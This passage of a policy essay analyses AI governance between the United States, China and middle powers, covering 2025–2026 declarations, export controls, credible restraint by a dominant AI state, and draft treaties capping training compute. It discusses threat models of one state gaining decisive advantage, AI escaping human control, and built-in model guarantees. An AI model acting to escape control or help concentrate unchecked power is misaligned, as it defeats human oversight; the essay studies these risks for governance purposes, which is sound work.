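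If China took the lead, its motive for accepting rules would probably change. It has more electricity than the United States and refines most of the minerals, so it would need fewer supplies from others. It would still want export markets, and it might value the approval of developing countries more than Washington does, because it has spent years calling for them to have a bigger voice. That could make China more willing to join institutions, though not necessarily ones that restrained its army or security services.

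### What the two governments did

The United States once supported common rules more than it does now. In 2023 the Biden administration published a legally non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed. The following year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The second Trump administration turned away from large multilateral agreements almost at once. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert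 "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The United States was more willing to build its own group. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). On 15 November ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

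The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that participants should protect and calls protecting them "a shared endeavor". It also sets out plans for working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It opposes "economic coercion" without naming who practises it. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technology, but it does not commit any signatory to supply anything or limit how signatories may use AI.

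China proposed its alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. The Standard reports that it has grown to 37 members, mostly developing countries, and includes Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Kazakhstan has joined both this organization and Pax Silica. The organization's slogan is "AI for All", and its stated aim is to prevent Western companies from monopolising the technology. Like Pax Silica, it mainly limits what the other side can do.

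Talks between the American and Chinese governments came closer to mutual restraint. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed on an AI safety channel and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first round and that the governments scheduled another for 27 November. By mid-November, their system for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working (VOA, 2026).

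Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, before a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Trump told NBC he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in AI-related military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own.

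This would be a real limit on both countries, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Americans have not explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had said how the understanding would work.

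It also does little to hold them back at present, because both armies still rely on human commanders. It will hold them back more as AI gets faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act before its enemies can, and that commanders under pressure may come to depend on the machine's recommendations. A state with much better AI would lose the most by waiting for a person to decide.

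### Whom each instrument limits

Of the main measures of 2025 and 2026, only the American export controls have the force of law, and they mostly restrict other countries.

| Instrument | Who accepted it | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States | Nobody in law |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Nobody in law. In practice it is aimed at outsiders, above all China |
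| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and 36 others | Mainly Western companies, if members buy less from them |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies, with Trump | The companies, if they choose to comply |
| US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | Both governments | Both, but only by asking them to share information |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Both armed forces, without a published text |
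| US chip export controls, tightened in November 2026 | Nobody: they are American regulations | Chinese buyers, foreign data centres and American chip sellers |

The White House Accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't restrict the American government. In Shenzhen Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

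The midterm elections may make even moderate commitments harder to deliver. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan of Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised China. Some Democrats want much stricter rules at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which would restrain the United States more than anything Trump has discussed with Xi.

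### What middle powers have asked for

Ikenberry's bargain depends on weaker states wanting the leader to restrain itself, but middle powers have mostly asked for other things. At Johannesburg, governments wanted help with digital infrastructure and a larger share of the benefits of AI. EU countries objected to the planned San Francisco Declaration, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They found its definitions vague, disliked the term "super intelligence", and thought it might limit their freedom to regulate. A News reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, still expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign a week after the others.

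Many middle powers are concerned enough about military AI to support UN talks on autonomous weapons, but their most urgent fear seems to be losing access to American chips and models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained in early December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The fear of losing access is much closer to Ernest Bevin's fear of abandonment in 1947 than to a fear of domination.

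The United States could respond by promising to keep supplying countries that followed agreed security rules. This would bind it in one respect, since it would give up the threat of cutting them off, and its companies would gain steadier customers. This would be easier to promise than a limit on military AI, but so far the United States has preferred to keep the threat.

Washington's partners are keeping their options open. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, highlighted AI cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. Such moves give middle powers a little leverage. They would have more if they made joint demands, but India, the Gulf states and the EU want quite different things from Washington.

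### The laboratories' own motives

American AI companies have a stronger reason than their government to want common limits. They overtake one another often, so none can count on leading for long. Each also has to worry that a rival's accident will bring regulation or public anger on all of them, and they know more than the government does about what their systems can do. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff within months.

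In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

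Views within Meta differ on this. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who had helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay in which he doubted that humanity could keep control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

Anthropic's unilateral step is a small example of strategic restraint. The company gave up some privacy in the hope that rivals would do the same, and OpenAI at least promised to. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, because each company would have to trust the others to hold back valuable models. Such an agreement among competitors might also break American antitrust law unless the government allowed it. The White House Accord, which came 17 days after Amodei's essay, dealt with controls and auditors but left the pace to the companies.

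If American companies slowed down together and Chinese ones did not, the American lead would last about seven months, on Emberson's average. Amodei has long supported chip controls on China, which could lengthen that period. He would use some of the lead to make AI safer, whereas Bessent treats staying ahead as the best safety measure. The companies can't settle that disagreement by themselves, because a government that wanted more powerful military systems could pay one of them not to slow down.

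## Whether the rules would survive a decisive capability gap

Suppose the United States agreed to limit its use of AI against other states when it led by only months, and that lead later became decisive. In the earlier two-period example, a leader that rose to 0.9 of the power gained about 0.13 by leaving the rules. If its share rose to 1.0 instead, it could get 0.95 net of enforcement, compared with 0.72 under the rules. The exit cost needed to keep it in the rules would therefore rise from about 0.13 to 0.23. If both sides had foreseen this, they would have agreed on a larger share for the leader, about 0.76, but it would still have gained about 0.19 by leaving.

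Meanwhile, the others' share without the rules would fall from 0.1 to zero. They would have to impose a larger loss on the leader just as they lost the ability to do so.

### What is left of each exit cost

The main exit costs would not all shrink at the same rate.

| Exit cost | With a lead of some months | With a decisive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other states refuse agreements that the leader wants | Little, unless the leader still wants willing partners |
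| Retaliation | Tariffs, sanctions, sabotage and, from nuclear powers, the threat of war | Nothing that would change the leader's mind |
| Supply dependence | Loss of chips, machines and minerals that it can't quickly replace | Little, once it has its own factories and substitutes |
| Domestic vetoes | Delay or refusal by a legislature or court | Possibly as much as before, if the government still obeys them |
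| Adapted interests | Opposition from firms and officials who have organised their work around the rules | Some, but leaving may now pay those firms better |

Reputation matters most to a state that expects to need other states' trust again. Finke thinks it would be the main reason for great powers to obey an agreement limiting AI, because most of the material penalties would be minor. He adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI and states without it still gain from trading with each other, though he considers those gains uncertain. A leader whose AI systems could do most of the work it now buys from abroad would have fewer future deals to lose by breaking the rules.

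Economic retaliation could weaken well before the gap was decisive. Suppose European customers bought 4 per cent of American output. If that output then quadrupled while European demand stayed the same, a complete European boycott would cost the United States only 1 per cent of its output. The European Union could still choose its targets cleverly, as it did over steel in 2003, but the American government could easily afford to compensate the exporters.

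Dependence on foreign suppliers would probably last longer, because even a very capable AI system would need time to build a chip factory. The suppliers would have to use their leverage while the leader still needed them, and using it would encourage the leader to build its own factories sooner. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would also hesitate to cut off the country that protects them. A leader that planned to break the rules could wait until its new factories were working.

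Domestic vetoes don't depend on other countries' power, so in principle they could bind a dominant state as firmly as a weak one. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. A president who could use such a system without many soldiers or officials would depend less on people who might refuse an unlawful order. Congress and the courts could keep their formal powers but lose much of their ability to stop him, and an AI attack might be over before Congress heard about it.

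Adapted interests take time to develop. North American carmakers spent years reorganising their factories around the 1965 trade agreement, but a decisive AI lead might arrive only a few years after governments signed the rules. The companies with the most influence over AI policy would also gain the most from dropping limits on AI. Firms that had adapted to the rules might still object, but by then AI could have put some of them out of business.

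### Whether one state could get that far ahead

The case for a decisive gap usually starts with AI systems that speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a lead of only a few months could be decisive if progress became explosive. In those months, one side might go from roughly human-level systems to far better ones and use them to design new weapons. He thought this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

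Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The leader would also have to be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions to examine what would follow, so their paper is not evidence that either will be met.

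AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could destroy command centres very quickly, and that AI could make it much easier to find missiles and submarines. The paper adds that even the impression that an enemy could do this might be enough to undermine deterrence. Nuclear forces are also slow to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, the navy might be unable to fix it in time.

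Sceptics reply that an attacker would have to do all of this almost perfectly. Patell and Guest cite work by Jim Mitre and colleagues at RAND, by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani in *Foreign Affairs*, and by Coates, who concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely. The leader would need several difficult technologies to work together to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads would leave about six, and missile defences would have to stop nearly all of those.

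A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps show how much certainty an attacker would need. If π is the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost, then the strike is worth attempting only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, victory must be worth more than about 12 if the attacker is 90 per cent sure of success, but only about 2 if the attacker is 99 per cent sure. If retaliation would do ten times as much damage, the attacker must be 99.9 per cent sure for a victory worth about 2 to be enough. The paper applies the formula to an ordinary nuclear standoff. It assumes that no such retaliation would threaten the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the sceptics dispute this assumption.

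No government could become this certain through rehearsal. It would have to trust its AI systems' estimates of where every submarine was and whether each cyberattack would work in a war that nobody had fought. The rival could also change its procedures faster than it could change its submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that weaker states losing ground might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Deterrence might therefore survive a large AI lead but become more likely to cause an accidental war.

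The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about nuclear war, at least for the early years of a lead, but it offers less reassurance about AI rules. China could believably threaten nuclear retaliation against an attempt to destroy its government, but hardly because the United States had expelled some inspectors or used AI to steal industrial secrets. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, and Japan, South Korea and Canada rely on American ones for protection. A lead could therefore remove most of the penalties for breaking an AI agreement long before it made the leader safe from nuclear attack.

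### Promising restraint before the lead arrives

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine the hardest promise a prospective leader could make, which is not to use a decisive advantage to threaten another state's survival. They call such a threat "trampling". They worry that a rival might attack American AI projects, even at some risk of nuclear war, if it expected to be trampled later. A believable promise would benefit the United States by making that attack less likely.

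They describe two reasons why rivals would find the promise hard to believe. Under the power-shift problem, penalties that restrain a state today may mean little to it once it is far richer and stronger. Under the type-shift problem, the state's intentions may change as well. Voters can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and the same president may become more aggressive when dominance is within reach. A state's good record offers limited reassurance about its future intentions, because no government has ever had such an advantage.

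A state can support a promise by accepting a cost, and the political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds. A sunk cost falls immediately and an instalment cost falls in the future, whether or not the state keeps its promise. A state ties its hands by arranging to bear a cost only if it breaks the promise, as when a public pledge exposes it to criticism. A reducible cost falls immediately, but the state recovers it by keeping its word.

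Patell and Guest use a simple model to compare these. The leader is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling its rival, or aggressive and gains a lot. The rival can't tell which, and must decide whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in this early war, the rival would lose 100 if trampled, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominance.

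A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and gain 50 from dominance later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would deter the restrained one first. The rival learns nothing from seeing either of them accept it. The same is true of instalment costs, since an aggressive leader can keep bearing them until it is ready to attack.

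Penalties and deposits, by contrast, can change what an aggressive leader wants to do. If it would lose at least 50 by breaking the promise, it has no reason to break it. It would still make the same promise as a restrained leader, so its rival could not tell which kind it faced but would have less need to know. Patell and Guest find an exception in which the promise does reveal the leader's type. An aggressive leader that feared its rival would catch up might prefer an early war to a promise that would stop it from using its advantage.

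The difficulty is making the penalty large enough. If dominance turned out to be worth 500 instead of 50, a penalty of 50 would no longer matter much. Governments would have to set the penalty before they knew how much dominance would be worth, and a penalty based on the worst case would probably be too large for any American president to accept.

The type-shift problem sets a separate limit. If no penalty would stop an aggressive leader, the rival must rely on the leader staying restrained. With the same numbers, the rival will attack early if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader will turn aggressive, because 20 per cent of 100 equals the cost of the war. The rival is much easier to reassure if it doubts that the technology will ever give the leader a decisive advantage. If it puts the chance of that at only one in four, the limit rises to 80 per cent.

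### Guarantees built into the technology

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or very difficult instead of only discouraging it. The United States might show that its AI systems could not design devastating weapons, or that they would refuse to help use such weapons even when their operators asked. If rivals were sure such a guarantee worked, they would not need to trust the president.

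A modest first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their systems should behave. This would signal an intention, but developers can't yet make a model follow its specification reliably, and they can rewrite the specification. Limits built into chips might be harder to remove, though one group of designers estimated in 2025 that the hardware could take several years to develop.

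Rivals would also have to check that the American systems they had seen were safe, which might require access to valuable secrets. They would then need to confirm that there were no other systems, which might mean monitoring large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even an honest guarantee about the AI could fail if someone else turned the system's ordinary scientific research into a weapon.

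The guarantee would have to apply to later systems too, since AI increasingly helps build its own successors. Each system would have to refuse to help build another that lacked the guarantee. That would be technically very difficult, and Patell and Guest warn that it might be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct a system's goals if they discover a mistake, and a guarantee that nobody could remove might prevent that.

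Their most concrete proposal for a deposit is to keep American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Until then, American companies could use them remotely for ordinary work, so they could stay there indefinitely. The United States therefore could not wait to get its deposit back before breaking its promise, as it could with money.

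It is hard to know how many chips would be enough. A deposit equal to a fifth of American computing power might seem enormous when governments agreed to it, but become trivial if the United States later built much better chips at home. A dominant United States might also try to recover the chips by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else, so the United States would have to strike the host and its other target at once. The host would have to be willing to do this, and be trusted by both Washington and its rivals. In November 2026 Washington was instead tightening its controls on chips in foreign data centres.

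Some other proposals are more speculative. "Active shields" are weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Each side would try to fool the other's sensors, so a simpler rule might be more reliable, such as disabling a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. Another proposal would automatically cut power to important military data centres if their owner attacked first. It resembles the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restored UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States could escape either restriction by building new systems without these controls, unless other states could detect the new systems.

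Patell and Guest conclude that it is difficult for the United States to make a credible promise of restraint when rivals are sure that it will become dominant and will want to trample them. A major government policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might still make the promise credible. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, where rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it. Rivals might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to last until they caught up.

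This conclusion about how to avoid an early war is sensible, but it leaves open whether the leader would keep its promise. A rival that saw only a small chance of American dominance might decide not to attack. If the United States became dominant anyway, the rival would no longer have the doubt that had reassured it, and the United States would face whatever penalties the two sides had arranged beforehand. A promise can therefore prevent war for years and still fail once the leader is able to break it.

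### Preventing dominance instead of restraining it

Governments could avoid relying on a dominant state's promise by stopping any state from becoming dominant. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would do this, though their main aim is to stop an AI system from escaping human control and killing everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers this outcome likely if companies continue on their present course. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other states to join.

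The treaty would prohibit anyone from using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

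The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable, because better methods let developers get the same results with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that would once have needed 243 times as much computing power. A cap on computing power alone would therefore still allow a leader to pull ahead through better research, possibly in secret.

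Finke starts from a similar cap but concentrates on how it should end. He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out when governments could safely relax the limits. If the members still could not agree, they could extend it by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre had taken about that long, and he wanted members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

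Other members would get only four months' warning before the leader resumed larger training runs. The leader would still have its chips and its best researchers, so it would probably start well ahead. Finke says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is much harder to leave. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the agreement would still allow other states to sabotage its AI projects or attack them militarily if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They also suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chip licences that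 several governments would have to renew.

| | Restraint after dominance | Finke's agreement | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up | Using its advantage to threaten other states' survival | Larger training runs, for a limited time | Larger training runs and research that makes AI more capable |
| When the limit has to work | After it becomes dominant | Before | Before |
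| What it loses by leaving | Its reputation and any deposit | Mostly its reputation | Its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, if it complies |
| Who can punish it | Mostly people at home, or whoever holds the deposit | States that are still fairly close behind | The same states, with permission to use force |

Preventing dominance has a large advantage over restraining a dominant state, because the other states would still be strong enough to punish a violation. In the two-period example, prevention would mean keeping the leader's share of power near 0.6 instead of letting it rise to 1.0 and then trying to limit what the leader did. Inspectors could also count chips and visit data centres more easily than they could predict how a president would behave in ten years.

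The draft still depends on someone being willing to confront the United States or China. To be deterred, a country that left and refused to give up its chips would have to fear sabotage or air strikes, but few governments would readily attack a nuclear power's data centres. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of itself, because inspecting a suspected site without warning needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Each would continue to watch the other with its own intelligence services, but it might find evidence of cheating and be unable to send inspectors to confirm it.

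A leader would also have to give up the prospect of winning. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement and that governments lack the political will to sign it. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the dangers of pursuing dominance could motivate a leader to accept restraint. If AI could make one state dominant, racing to build it would give a rival reason to attack first, and the winner might lose control of the system. They expect the risk of losing control to be greatest during a rapid leap in capability, which is also the most likely way to achieve dominance. A well-informed government that cared mainly about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint if it could verify the other side's compliance.

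The argument is persuasive for a government that takes all of these dangers seriously. But a government that believed in the prize and doubted the dangers would still want to race, and American officials in late 2026 sounded closer to that position. Before giving up their own projects, rivals would have to believe that this attitude could change.

The nuclear talks of 1946 show how disagreement over the order of the steps can also prevent a deal. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons when its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and neither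 side gave way.

An AI agreement signed before any state was dominant would avoid part of this problem, because no state would have to surrender a weapon that others lacked. Each could stop at a common limit while inspectors checked that the others did too. This becomes harder as the gap grows, because the leader would have to destroy or share models it had already built, and weaker states would worry about what it had hidden.

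### When a bigger lead favours binding

Ikenberry's claim that a bigger gap in power favours an institutional bargain seems to conflict with this. In the two-period example, the two sides gained from a deal only because it saved them the enforcement cost. If AI let a dominant leader control others at no cost, their consent would save the leader nothing. The least the leader would accept would then equal the most the others would concede, so neither side could gain by bargaining.

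His claim makes sense while the leader still wants things it can't take or make, coercion requires a lot of resources, and the lead is likely to shrink. The United States was in roughly this position in 1945. It wanted Western Europe's industry on its side, it could not have governed Western Europe by force without committing large resources, and it had no reason to think its nuclear monopoly would be permanent. A country with a large AI lead could be in a similar position if rivals were likely to copy the technology within a decade and it still needed foreign factories and bases. Such a leader might offer generous terms to preserve its position, and keep to them out of self-interest.

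The opposite view is correct if AI replaces most of what the leader gets from other states, makes surveillance and coercion easy, and helps the leader stay ahead. In that case, a bigger lead gives weaker states more reason to want rules and the leader less reason to accept them. Whether earlier rules survived would depend mainly on the leader's domestic politics and on any safeguards it could not remove.

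The two views may describe different stages of the same lead. A leader's interest in binding could grow as it moved ahead and had more to protect, then fall as it came to need other states less. The fall would probably begin before the leader could safely attack a nuclear power, because it could do without foreign customers and suppliers while still fearing a rival's missiles. That fear might keep a cautious government from threatening the rival's survival for many years, but it would do much less to stop that government from breaking rules that no rival would go to war over.
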